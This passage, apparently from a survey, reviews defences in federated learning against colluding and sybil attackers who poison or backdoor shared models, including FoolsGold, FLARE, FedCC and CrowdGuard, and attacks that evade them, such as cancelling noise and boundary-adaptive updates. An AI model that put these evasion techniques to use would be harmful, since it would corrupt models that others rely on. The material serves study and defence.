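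FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker. On the network traffic data, it penalised an honest contributor for resembling the attacker, and the model got worse at recognising that contributor's class. To address this, Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, setting $f=1$. They then staged two attacks on MNIST at once, one by five sybils and one by a single attacker who sent an update pointing directly towards its goal. Used alone, FoolsGold missed the single attacker and Multi-Krum failed against the sybils, but the combination stopped both attacks.

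They also switched off parts of FoolsGold one at a time, each under an attack that the part was meant to counter.

- Without update histories, an attack by five sybils on MNIST got through. The sybils trained on one image at a time, and a fifth of their images were not poisoned, which made their updates vary a lot from round to round.
- Without pardoning, the attack on the network traffic model still failed, but the model made more errors, especially on the targeted class, because FoolsGold penalised honest contributors.
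- Without the logarithm, the 990 sybils succeeded. If each had kept an influence of 0.051, as in the example above, together they would have had about 50 times the influence of the one honest contributor with images of 1s.

In most of these tests, each honest contributor had data from a single class, which suits FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues therefore varied how much the contributors' data overlapped, from one class each to a uniform sample of all classes, separately for honest contributors and sybils. With ten honest contributors and five sybils, the attack success rate on the digits and the faces stayed below 1% in all 25 combinations, including those where only 10% of a sybil's data was poisoned. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of training batches, which made honest updates differ even when the data had the same distribution. Sybils who know how FoolsGold works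 can attack more successfully by shaping their updates directly.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) introduces SybilWall, which adapts FoolsGold's idea to training without a server. SybilWall combines a check for similarity between sybils with a protocol that passes information between contributors at random.

### When most contributors are attackers

FoolsGold did much worse in a later experiment. In *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers*, Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2022) divided MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, randomly and unevenly among 50 contributors. The attackers swapped two labels in their own data, such as 0 and 1, and trained as normal. The table gives the attack success rate after 30 rounds.

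| Share of attackers | MNIST, FoolsGold | MNIST, plain averaging | Fashion-MNIST, FoolsGold | Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 34% | 6% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 25.1% | 43.2% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 77.4% | 100% | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| 70% | 100% | 96.4% | 76.3% | 71.7% |

At 70%, FoolsGold performed worse than no defence. Ranjan and colleagues explain that it mistakenly excluded honest contributors and needs many rounds to detect attackers.

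Differences in the data help explain why FoolsGold withstood 99% sybils in Fung and colleagues' experiment but failed against 60% attackers in Ranjan and colleagues' later one. In the first, all 990 sybils had the same poisoned images, and the honest contributors had no digits in common. In the second, each attacker had different data, most of it correctly labelled, and the honest contributors' data overlapped. Fung and colleagues also tested overlapping data, but with only five sybils among fifteen contributors. The number of rounds probably matters too, since their MNIST runs lasted 3,000 rounds. The later experiment is the closer guide for colluders who are separate organisations with their own data.

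Ranjan and colleagues propose two defences that use the whole network of similarities instead of each contributor's closest match. They measure similarity by correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting the mean. Both defences rely on the assumption that any two attackers are more similar than any two honest contributors, and that any two honest contributors are more similar than an attacker and an honest contributor.

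For example, three attackers might have correlations of 0.9 with each other and three honest contributors 0.5 with each other, with 0.2 between the groups. The first method builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the contributors through the strongest possible links without forming a loop. It takes two of the 0.9 links (a third would close a loop), two of the 0.5 links, and one 0.2 link to join the groups. The server then cuts the weakest link, which separates the two groups, and excludes the group with the higher average correlation. Ranjan and colleagues prove that this finds exactly the attackers whenever their assumption holds.

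The second method looks for the group with the highest density, meaning the average correlation between its members. The density of all six contributors in the example is 0.40. The server tries removing each contributor in turn and keeps them out if the density rises. Removing the honest contributors one by one raises it to 0.44, then 0.55 and finally 0.9, whereas removing an attacker from the original six lowers it to 0.36. The server then compares the density of the removed contributors with that of the remaining ones and excludes the denser group.

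Both methods kept the attack success rate at 0% on MNIST in all the reported tests, which ranged from 10% to 70% attackers, and at 3.5% or less on Fashion-MNIST. The spanning tree method took between 2 and 29 rounds to identify every attacker, and the density method took between 9 and 24.

Both methods exclude contributors even in a round where everyone is honest. The spanning-tree method still cuts a link and excludes one side, and the density method still excludes the denser set. The reported tests all included attackers, so they don't measure how much harm this does. The assumption would also fail if there were two unrelated groups of colluders, because attackers from different groups needn't be alike. Cutting one link can't separate both groups from the honest contributors. FoolsGold avoids this problem because it penalises a contributor for even one close match, and it stopped five separate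 groups in Fung and colleagues' tests.

### A fixed threshold

If the server excludes only pairs whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, it doesn't have to accuse someone in every round. In *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.8 and reject any contributor whose update exceeds it with anyone else's. They chose this threshold by experiment, reasoning that honest updates are never extremely similar, even with IID data.

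The threshold is one of four parts, which the server applies in sequence:

1. It favours contributors with a good record, both overall and over the last ten rounds in which they took part. An attacker therefore can't live off a reputation from early in training.
2. It rejects contributors who exceed the threshold.
3. It looks for outliers among the rest. To reduce random variation, it mixes in a little of each contributor's previous updates and scales the results to the same length. It then finds the direction in which they vary most and scores each by its distance from the average along that direction. A clustering algorithm, k-means, splits the contributors into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The server rejects the high-scoring group unless the two groups point in similar enough directions.
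4. It runs the surviving updates through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce reliable past updates. Where the autoencoder reproduces an update badly, the server uses the autoencoder's version instead.

After an algorithm splits contributors into groups, the server still has to decide which group to reject. Wan and colleagues reject the one further from the average. AUROR, an earlier defence that Fung and colleagues describe, clusters the changes to the most important weights and removes small clusters that are far from the rest. This assumes that honest contributors are the majority for each of those weights. Ranjan and colleagues instead exclude the more tightly knit group.

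Wan and colleagues argue that simply combining a search for similar updates with a search for outliers must reject honest contributors, because the two searches rest on opposite assumptions. FoolsGold and Multi-Krum have been combined successfully, which suggests that this claim is too strong. However, Multi-Krum removes $f$ updates in every round, and the test of the combination used $f=1$ with exactly one lone attacker. Without that attacker, Multi-Krum might have removed an honest contributor who held the only examples of some digit.

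The main test of the four-part defence used 50 contributors and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one attack, called "a little is enough", the colluders add noise to an honest update, keeping the noise small enough to go unnoticed but large enough to harm the model. Without any attack, plain averaging reached 75.5% accuracy.

| Share of attackers | Krum | Median | FLTrust | Four-part defence |
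|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.1% | 67.8% | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 56.2% | 73.4% |
| 48% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.4% | 71.6% |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of 10%. The FLTrust defence compares each update with a reference update that the server computes from its own clean dataset. The four-part defence needs no such dataset. It also lost little accuracy under attack when the contributors' data differed greatly. At the most extreme setting, it reached 53.6% with 30% attackers, compared with 54.4% without an attack.

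When Wan and colleagues left out the threshold, accuracy with 30% attackers fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Leaving out any other part lowered accuracy by at most 2 points under the same attack, so the threshold was the most useful single component. Even without it, the defence was 12 points ahead of FLTrust. Under another colluding attack, in which attackers reverse the direction of an honest update, leaving out the threshold lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Leaving it out made almost no difference against two attacks without collusion.

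Wan and colleagues compared their defence with five others, none of which checks for excessive similarity, so the results don't show whether a fixed threshold works better than FoolsGold's relative scores. They also acknowledge that accuracy falls when attackers are in the majority, a case Ranjan and colleagues' methods handled well.

The threshold of 0.8 may not carry over to other training set-ups. A contributor's update is a sum of many small training steps, so the earlier arithmetic for update histories also applies here. If honest contributors have similar data, training longer between rounds cancels more of the noise and makes their updates more alike. A similarity that honest pairs never reach after three passes over a small dataset might be normal after thirty passes over a large one. Colluders can also pass this check by keeping the cosine similarity of their updates just below the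 threshold, for example at 0.79.

### Comparing one layer at a time

Colluders' updates may be very similar in one layer of the model and not at all in the others. Comparing whole updates can hide this, because the overall cosine is roughly an average of the layers' cosines, weighted towards layers with larger changes. For example, suppose the output layer accounts for 10% of the squared length of two colluders' updates. If their cosine is 0.95 in that layer and 0 everywhere else, the overall cosine is only 0.095. For deep networks, FoolsGold compares output layers, so it would probably detect this pair, but it would probably miss them if it compared whole updates.

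*Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* presents CosDefense, which also uses only the last layer but doesn't compare contributors with each other. In each round, the server computes the cosine similarity between the last layer of the shared model and that of each contributor's update, and removes contributors who score much higher than average. It can therefore flag a lone attacker, and it needs no history, but it doesn't show which contributors are working together.

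A single layer has fewer weights than the full model, so chance similarities are larger, typically about 0.03 in a layer with 1,000 weights. Checking every layer separately also requires more comparisons, so the server needs a higher similarity threshold for flagging colluders. If it checks only the last layer, colluders could concentrate their changes in earlier layers.

Some newer defences limit the damage from bad updates without searching for groups. *FedSECA* (2025) combines the contributors' updates one coordinate at a time, after an "election" that decides whether each value should go up or down. It also shows that checking the length of updates is not enough, because several known attacks produce updates about as long as honest ones but pointing in a different direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026)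 makes each contributor's share of the average adjustable during training, aiming to handle both attackers and very different honest data. Such methods may be enough if the goal is only a sound model, but finding out which contributors worked together still requires comparing them with each other.

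## What is gained by comparing what the models compute?

Honest training on different data changes most of a model's weights, and an attacker can hide a backdoor among those changes. Wang and colleagues cite an attack whose poisoned model was about as close to each honest model as the honest models were to each other, or closer, and still gave the label the attacker wanted. The attacker trains the model both to learn the backdoor and to stay close to honest weights. Several defences therefore compare the models' responses instead of their weights.

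Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for looking at the penultimate layer, the one just before the output. Suppose two models have the same output-layer weights $\Omega$ and respond to an input with $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the penultimate layer. Their output probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ then satisfy

$$\lVert q_1-q_2\rVert\le\lVert\Omega\rVert\,\lVert r_1-r_2\rVert.$$

Contributors all start from the same weights and train only briefly, so their output layers should be nearly the same. Two models that give very different answers must therefore already differ in the penultimate layer.

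Comparing what the models compute doesn't guarantee detection, since the server's inputs don't contain the backdoor's trigger. An attacker could also change only the output layer's parameters, $\Omega$, which leaves the penultimate layer unchanged. The case for the approach is mainly experimental. On two datasets of everyday images and one of tissue images, Wang and colleagues found that poisoned models' penultimate-layer responses were separate from those of honest models, under both backdoor and untargeted attacks.

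### From test images to suspects

Zhang and colleagues compare the models' final outputs. In each round, the server does the following.

1. It takes 100 clean test examples of each class, runs every contributor's model on them and records the outputs.
2. It builds each contributor's dissimilarity matrix from the outputs. With ten classes, each matrix contains 499,500 distinct distances.
3. For every pair of contributors, it computes the Pearson distance between their matrices, which is one minus the correlation.
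4. It gives each contributor a "local outlier factor", which compares how isolated the contributor is with how isolated its neighbours are.
5. It removes contributors who score above a threshold, usually 1.5, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats until nobody exceeds the threshold.

To compute the score in step 4, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between contributors $i$ and $j$, and let $N_i$ be the $k$ contributors nearest to $i$. Zhang and colleagues set $k$ to half the number of contributors still under consideration. If $D_j$ is the distance from $j$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, the density around $i$ is

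$$\rho_i=\left(\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_i}\max(D_j,\,d_{ij})\right)^{-1},$$

and the local outlier factor is the average of $\rho_j/\rho_i$ over the neighbours $j$. Suppose nine honest models are at a distance of 0.1 from each other and one poisoned model is at 0.4 from all of them. The density is 10 around an honest model and 2.5 around the poisoned one. The honest models score 1 and the poisoned model scores 4.

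Repeating the calculation helps when the attackers differ in strength. A mildly poisoned model can look ordinary while its neighbours include other attackers' models, because those models are isolated too. Once the server removes the most obvious attackers, honest models replace them as neighbours and the mildly poisoned model's score rises.

A threshold of 1.5 can still be too high when there are many attackers or the data vary. In a refined version, the server makes one pass with that threshold, then flags the remaining contributors whose average distance from the others is above the mean. It lowers the threshold to the flagged contributors' average score and resumes removing contributors. Some contributors will always be above the mean, even if everyone is honest, so the server lowers the threshold only if the flagged contributors are further from the others than any honest contributor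 was early in training. This assumes that there were no attacks in the early rounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers typically wait, because averaging can cancel a backdoor planted early.

### Thirty configurations

The main test used ten contributors, three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two text datasets (AG News and Yahoo Answers). The share of attackers was 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40%, the attack came in round 10, 20 or 30, and the data were IID or non-IID. This makes 30 configurations per dataset, six of them without attackers. The attackers added a trigger to 20% of their images or 5% of their texts.

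Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 97.6%. F1 combines the share of accused contributors who are attackers with the share of attackers whom the server accuses. If the server catches the only attacker but also accuses one honest contributor, F1 is 0.67. If it catches all four of four attackers and accuses one honest contributor, F1 is 0.89.

The main baseline, Spectral, comes from *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). The server first trains a model on public data and records the updates. It then trains an autoencoder to reproduce those updates from a short summary. During federated training, the server rejects every contributor's update that the autoencoder reproduces worse than average. Spectral uses only a random sample of each update's entries to save computation.

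| F1 score | Spectral, IID | Zhang and colleagues, IID | Spectral, non-IID | Zhang and colleagues, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| AG News | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The detailed results imply that, on all datasets except Yahoo Answers, a configuration without attackers scored 1 if the server accused nobody and 0 if it accused anyone. Spectral always accuses someone, because some errors are always above average. With IID data on MNIST, it identified exactly the attackers in all 12 attacked configurations but averaged only 0.80, because it scored 0 in the configurations without attackers. Counting only attacked configurations, the averages over all datasets are 0.98 for the new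 method and 0.71 for Spectral. The new method is still better when there are no attackers. It made one false accusation across all 30 such tests, whereas Spectral accused 30 to 60% of the honest contributors.

The non-IID results are less impressive than they look because the contributors' data was only mildly uneven. Zhang and colleagues divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give contributors uneven shares of each class, and set its parameter $\alpha$ to 0.9. Smaller values make the shares more uneven. *FedCC* (Jeong, Son and colleagues, 2022), a paper on another defence, describes values above 0.5 as close to IID and uses 0.2.

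When 40% of the contributors attacked in every round, the attack success rate stayed below 5% on all five datasets. With Spectral, it reached 56.4% on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. The method also worked against attackers who kept their updates close to the previous round's honest average, the tactic that motivates comparing responses. On Fashion-MNIST, it found all of these attackers and flagged no honest contributors.

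The server doesn't simply measure accuracy on its clean examples because that can miss a backdoor, as the results for another baseline, BaFFLe, show. BaFFLe checks for unusual changes in the shared model's errors on each class and can reject the whole round. It did better on the text datasets, where the attack caused visible errors, than on images, where the backdoored models stayed accurate on ordinary inputs. The new method's F1 for detecting a poisoned round was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than BaFFLe's on average.

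Excluding contributors can lower the model's accuracy. In one non-IID test on Fashion-MNIST, with an Apple logo as the trigger, accuracy was 81.7% with exclusion and 86.7% with plain averaging. The server may have discarded some honest contributors' work, and it also lost whatever the attackers had learned from their clean data.

The check took 2 to 9 seconds per round with ten contributors. Spectral took less than a tenth of a second but first needed 7 to 75 minutes of preparation, and BaFFLe took between 18 seconds and 6 minutes. On Yahoo Answers, the check took 9 seconds with ten contributors and 20 to 30 seconds with 20. This growth is somewhat faster than linear, as one would expect when the number of pairs of contributors rises from 45 to 190, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as linear.

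None of this shows how much comparing responses helps by itself, because Spectral also differs from the new method in how it makes the comparison and where it sets the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also did not test FoolsGold or any other defence that looks for excessive similarity.

### What if the colluders form a tight cluster?

The local outlier factor is meant to find isolated models, but colluders' models can be close together. Suppose there are ten contributors. The honest models are 0.1 from each other and 0.4 from the colluders' models, which are only 0.01 from each other. The scores below use five neighbours for each model.

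| Colluders | Honest contributor's score | Colluder's score | Removed at a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | The colluder |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 | The three colluders |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | The four colluders |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
| 6 | 16.6 | 1 | The four honest contributors |

Four colluders can't escape detection by making their models similar. Each has only three other colluders near it, so its five nearest neighbours include two honest models, and the distance to those determines its density. This works because $k$ is half the number of contributors. If $k$ were 3, the four colluders would have only each other as neighbours and would score 1. If six contributors collude, they are the majority, and the server removes all the honest ones.

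In larger groups, the method can fail before the colluders reach half. With the same distances and 100 contributors, 45 colluders score just 1.36, because only six of each colluder's 50 neighbours are honest. In the second stage, the honest models have the larger average distance from the others, 0.236 against 0.227, so the server treats them as the candidates and lowers the threshold to their average score, about 1. The server then rejects the colluders, but it also rejects every honest contributor who scores slightly above that average.

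The attackers in the experiments each trained separately on their own poisoned data and didn't form such a cluster. Zhang and colleagues found that the attackers' models resembled each other, though less closely than honest models did, and attribute the resemblance to the shared backdoor. The finding that poisoned models lie scattered therefore applies to attackers who share a goal but don't coordinate their responses. Clones, or colluders who send copies of one model, would be much closer together.

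The method also detects only that a contributor is unusual. If the server removes three contributors, they may be attackers working together, separate attackers, or hospitals with unusual patients. The server already has the distances between their models, which would be some evidence of whether they colluded, but the algorithm doesn't use them for this.

### FLARE counts neighbours

FLARE uses no threshold and never fully excludes a contributor. The server needs only ten clean examples, all from one class. It records each model's penultimate-layer responses to them, typically ten vectors with 128 entries, and measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between every two models. For each model, the server then gives one vote to every contributor in the closest half. A contributor with $c_i$ votes gets a weight in the average proportional to $e^{c_i}$, so three extra votes multiply its weight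 by about 20.

In the example with six honest contributors and four tightly clustered colluders, each colluder gets three votes, all from its allies. The honest contributors get six or seven each, because each colluder must cast its two remaining votes for honest models. The colluders get about 2% of the total weight. With five colluders among ten contributors, the two sides have equal weight, and with six the colluders have 98%. Wang and colleagues therefore state that counting neighbours works against this kind of collusion as long as fewer than half the contributors are attackers.

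That also requires honest models to be closer to each other than to the colluders. Models scattered around a centre are further from each other than from the centre, so colluders near it could be every model's closest neighbours. If honest models are 0.5 apart and each of the four colluders is 0.4 from every honest model, every honest model votes for all four colluders, who then receive over 99% of the weight. The local outlier factor also misses the colluders, because all ten scores lie between 0.96 and 1.02 and the server removes none of the models. When honest data differ widely, both methods can therefore miss a colluding minority, provided the colluders can produce such central responses and still do harm.

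Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with ten contributors, including one attacker for backdoors and three for untargeted attacks. In a separate test with 20 contributors, the attack success rate stayed close to zero until attackers made up about 30% of the group, and they call detection challenging beyond that level. FLARE also needed at least seven clean examples. The non-IID data were again mild, since every contributor had examples of at least eight of the ten classes. On these data, two backdoor attacks succeeded 1.6% and 5% of the time under FLARE, compared with 75% and 100% under Krum.

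FLTrust is the most informative baseline for judging whether to compare weights or responses, because it relies on the server's clean data, as FLARE does, but compares updates. Across three datasets and two backdoor attacks, attack success rates were as high as 40% with FLTrust and all zero with FLARE.

FLARE did far worse when Jeong and colleagues ran it. Both groups tested it on CIFAR-10 with IID data, three attackers among ten contributors and the same untargeted attack on Krum. Wang and colleagues reported 66.5% accuracy, but Jeong and colleagues got 25.8%, about half what plain averaging achieved in their set-up. Jeong and colleagues blame FLARE's use of one weight for a contributor's whole model. They also used different networks from Wang and colleagues, trained attackers for twice as many passes as honest contributors, and started the defences only after 30 rounds. FLARE's steep exponential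 weighting may also have contributed, since it can let a few popular models dominate the average.

### FedCC does without inputs

The server in FedCC has no clean data. Its algorithm compares the weights of the models' penultimate layers without running the models on any input, although Jeong and colleagues describe the method as comparing penultimate-layer representations. It compares these weights using a measure designed for models' responses to inputs.

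The server scores each contributor by the centred kernel alignment (CKA), using a Gaussian kernel, between the contributor's penultimate layer and that of the current shared model. It splits the scores into two groups with k-means, trusts the larger group, and builds the new penultimate layer from that group alone. For every other layer, the server averages all contributors, weighted by their CKA scores, so suspected attackers still have some influence there.

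Jeong and colleagues tried other measures and kept the rest of the method the same. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data under two untargeted attacks, one designed to defeat the median and the other Multi-Krum.

| Measure | Attack on the median | Attack on Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel CKA | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| MMD | 40.9% | 32.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 33.9% | 10.0% |
| Euclidean distance | 27.8% | 41.6% |
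| Linear CKA | 13.1% | 39.6% |

Kernel CKA narrowly had the highest accuracy in both cases, and a different measure came second each time. With IID data, all the measures except linear CKA were within two percentage points of each other under the attack on Multi-Krum, so the choice of measure matters mainly when honest contributors' data differ.

In the main non-IID tests, FedCC reached 52.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack on Krum, compared with 33.7% for plain averaging and 41.9% for FLTrust. Jeong and colleagues tried one to four attackers among ten contributors, and up to 15 among 50. In the larger test, FedCC's accuracy was only 34.3%, but this was still higher than the accuracy of the alternatives they ran.

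In the paper's most relevant test for collusion, four attackers each planted one part of a shared trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images with non-IID data was 52.3%, the best of all the defences, but this is weak evidence of whether the backdoor worked. The paper leaves out the model's confidence in the attackers' label for this attack because it fluctuated a lot.

FedCC reduces each contributor to a single score, so colluders don't have to resemble honest models in detail, only to be about as similar to the shared model as the largest honest group is. Suppose three honest contributors with unusual data score 0.7, while three other honest contributors and four colluders score about 0.95. The server flags the three with unusual data and keeps every colluder. Because k-means always makes two groups, the server flags someone even when everybody is honest. *PenTiDef* (2026), which presents a similar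 defence for detecting intrusions in industrial networks, notes that FedCC's representations may be unstable with non-IID data.

### CrowdGuard asks the contributors

Contributors' own data may be the best data for checking a model. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), contributors receive each other's models, run them on their private data and look for suspicious changes in individual hidden neurons. They measure these changes with a "Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric", remove suspicious models one after another and report back to the server. The system uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer's processor, because someone who can freely examine a model may learn about the data it was trained on.

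Contributors can lie about each other's models as easily as about their own, so colluders can approve each other and accuse honest contributors. The server therefore clusters the reports in several stages before acting on them. This design relies on more than half the contributors being honest.

Dmitrienko (2023), one of the system's designers, illustrates in slides about it why finding clusters isn't enough. With one backdoor and IID data, the models form an honest group and a poisoned group. Several backdoors produce several poisoned groups, and non-IID data can split the honest models too. The server may then find four clusters and be unable to tell which are honest. Choosing the largest is safe only if the honest models stay together. If 60 honest contributors split into three clusters of 20, while 40 colluders form a single cluster, the colluders have the largest cluster despite being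 a minority.

Inspecting models on many private datasets gives the server evidence beyond the clusters. A hospital with rare cases can recognise that another hospital's model handles them sensibly, even though a small central test set might not include such cases. The benefit depends on honest inspectors having relevant data, and the final decision still depends on whether they outnumber the colluders.

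### Where does the clean data come from?

| Defence | What it compares | Clean data | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity matrices | Outputs | 100 examples of each class, held by the server | 1–4 of 10 and 2–8 of 20 in tests |
| FLARE | Penultimate-layer responses | 10 examples of one class, held by the server | 1 or 3 of 10 and 1–6 of 20 in tests |
| FedCC | Penultimate-layer weights | None | 1–4 of 10 and up to 15 of 50 in tests |
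| CrowdGuard | Hidden-layer behaviour | Contributors' own data | Fewer than half, by assumption |

FoolsGold assumes that the server has no clean examples, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it normally has some test data for measuring the shared model's performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that one or more trusted contributors could donate the few clean examples that FLARE needs. Either source is plausible for photographs, but even a small donation of medical records or private messages may be the kind of data sharing that federated learning was supposed to avoid.

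The examples also have to cover the behaviour that the attackers change. FLARE's ten examples come from one class, so an attack that affects only other classes might not change how the models respond to these examples. Zhang and colleagues found that detection improved with more examples and then levelled off, but they drew the examples from the same datasets as the contributors' data, so their results don't show what happens when the server's examples come from somewhere else.

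Newer defences use variations of these methods. *SHERPA* (2025) clusters contributors by which features of an input most affect their models' answers, using a technique called SHAP. Those features could help justify excluding a contributor. *Fed-LSAE*, built for detecting cyberattacks, feeds penultimate-layer representations into an autoencoder to identify malicious contributors. *FedMID* (2024) uses the outputs of intermediate layers but needs no dataset.

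In FLARE and in the method of Zhang and colleagues, the server uses its clean data to compare contributors with each other, so colluders benefit if they can form the largest group of similar models. The server could instead use clean data to learn what honest training looks like, and colluders would then gain nothing by resembling each other. Spectral works this way. Li and colleagues tested it with 50 attackers among 100 contributors and reported that it detected the attacks accurately and removed almost all of their effect.

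However, such a reference has to be good. FLTrust also relies on one. Accuracy with FLTrust fell to 11.6% when Wang and colleagues tested it on images of tissue samples under an untargeted attack, compared with 69.0% for plain averaging and 76.4% for FLARE.

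## How do colluders who know the defence avoid it?

Every defence that compares contributions assumes something about what colluders will send, for example that their updates are alike or fall outside the range of honest updates. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its contributions to pass it. This takes little secret information, since the server sends every contributor the current model each round, most defences are public, and colluders can compare their updates before sending them. Published attacks differ mainly in which assumption they violate.

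### Noise that cancels out

FoolsGold penalises contributors whose updates point in similar directions. Fung and colleagues expected that sybils who made their updates less alike would also weaken their attack. They then looked for ways sybils could avoid this trade-off.

One way is for a pair of sybils to choose a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. A larger group can use several such vectors at right angles to each other, one for each pair. Suppose four sybils want to send the same poisoned update $p$, which has length 1. They add the noise vectors $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 3 and are at right angles to $p$ and to each other. The noise lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to −0.8 for pairs with opposite noise and to 0.1 for all other pairs, but the four updates still add up to $4p$.

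FoolsGold's importance ratings are meant to discount noise in weights that hardly affect the model. Fung and colleagues tested them against two sybils. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the weights, but almost never worked when it compared only the most important ones, fewer than 10% of the total. When the server compared only 1%, the model became less accurate because honest contributors also looked like colluders. Counting each weight in proportion to its size worked about as well as the best cut-off, so the server doesn't have to choose one.

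Another attack exploits FoolsGold's memory of past updates. Each sybil calculates how similar its past updates are to those of the other sybils, just as the server would. It sends a poisoned update only if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise sends noise. If each sybil sends poison a quarter of the time, it takes four to match one honest contributor. In a test, again with two sybils on MNIST, FoolsGold caught the attack whenever the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01, the adversary needed at least ten sybils for every honest contributor who opposed the attack, whereas under plain averaging it only has to outnumber those contributors.

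A ten-to-one ratio is hard to reach if the colluders are hospitals, but not if they are free accounts. Fung and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell how many sybils it needs, because it doesn't know how many honest contributors hold data from the targeted class. That matters less if the attacker can create far more accounts than necessary, and Fung and colleagues accept that enough sybils with a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold.

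Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues, in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, tested the cancelling noise with more attackers. They gave 40 contributors similar samples of MNIST and made between 4 and 20 of them label 1s as 7s. The attackers worked in groups of four, as in the example above, and replaced the least important 10% of each update with noise. With 12 attackers, FoolsGold withstood noise about 10 times the size of a typical entry in the update. At 100 times, the model's accuracy on 1s fell to zero. Larger numbers of attackers needed less noise.

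With the noise added, honest contributors looked more alike than the attackers did, so FoolsGold reduced the influence of the honest ones and the model learned mostly from the attackers. The noise was in weights that FoolsGold's importance ratings should have discounted, which suggests that this version compared all weights equally.

Siriwardhana and colleagues' remedy relies on so much noise making an update large. The server splits the updates into two groups by the average size of their entries. If one group's average is at least $K$ times the other's, the server discards the larger updates. Otherwise, it runs FoolsGold. With 12 attackers and $K$ no higher than 1.5, this stopped the attack in all 20 repeats at every noise level they tried, from 80 to 120. With $K=2$, it stopped the attack in as few as one of 20 repeats. However, a low $K$ risks discarding honest updates when nobody is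 attacking, because they also differ in size.

Attackers can respond by shrinking their noisy updates to a normal length. Each of the four updates in the example has length 3.2, so shrinking it to length 1 would leave about a third of the poison, and the attackers would need about three times as many sybils.

### Staying within the honest range

Multi-Krum, the median and many other defences rely on harmful updates being outliers. Two older attacks, "a little is enough" (2019) and Min-Max (2021), work with updates that are not outliers.

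In "a little is enough", the colluders estimate the average and spread of the honest values for each weight, and send a value slightly to one side of the average. If they shift by one standard deviation, about one in six honest values for each weight is further out on the same side. If the model has $d$ weights and the honest values for each have standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical honest update is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the honest average, and so is the colluders' update. Two honest updates are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, as are an honest update and a colluder's, so a test that looks for outliers by distance can't single out the colluders.

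The attack still does damage because the honest contributors' deviations are random and mostly cancel in the average, while the colluders' deviations all point the same way. With 80 honest contributors and 20 colluders, the honest contributors' deviations move the average by about $0.09\,\sigma\sqrt d$ and the colluders' move it by $0.2\,\sigma\sqrt d$.

In the Min-Max attack, the colluders choose a harmful direction and shift their update along it as far as they can while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. They can shift it further when honest contributors' data differ more.

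In the standard form of both attacks, all the colluders send the same vector. A search for outliers misses them, but a search for excessive similarity catches them. This may be why the fixed threshold of 0.8 was the most useful part of Wan and colleagues' defence against "a little is enough".

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a more general attack. It describes each defence by the boundary between the updates it trusts and those it rejects or discounts. This boundary is sharp in Multi-Krum and gradual in other defences. The attackers use the previous round's overall update as an estimate of the centre of the range of honest updates. They start from updates that the defence would accept, then change the direction of these updates, partly by flipping the signs of some entries. Each round pushes the model slightly off course and moves the centre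 for the next round, so the damage builds up.

Zhao and colleagues tested this attack and six others against plain averaging and 12 defences published between 2017 and 2024. There were 1,000 contributors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, and the server picked a tenth of them at random in each of 2,000 rounds. The table shows the final model's error on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 90%.

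| Defence | "A little is enough" | Min-Max | Boundary-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.0% | 52.2% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 90.0% | 45.6% |
| Median | 73.6% | 11.4% | 83.6% |
| FoolsGold | 11.6% | 11.6% | 90.0% |
| FLAME | 14.8% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| RoseAgg | 39.0% | 32.2% | 19.9% |

FoolsGold did very well against the two older attacks, as expected if the colluders sent identical updates, but failed completely against the new one. On Fashion-MNIST, the error under the new attack was 90% with FoolsGold but only 32% with plain averaging. FoolsGold probably suppressed honest contributors there, as it did under the cancelling noise.

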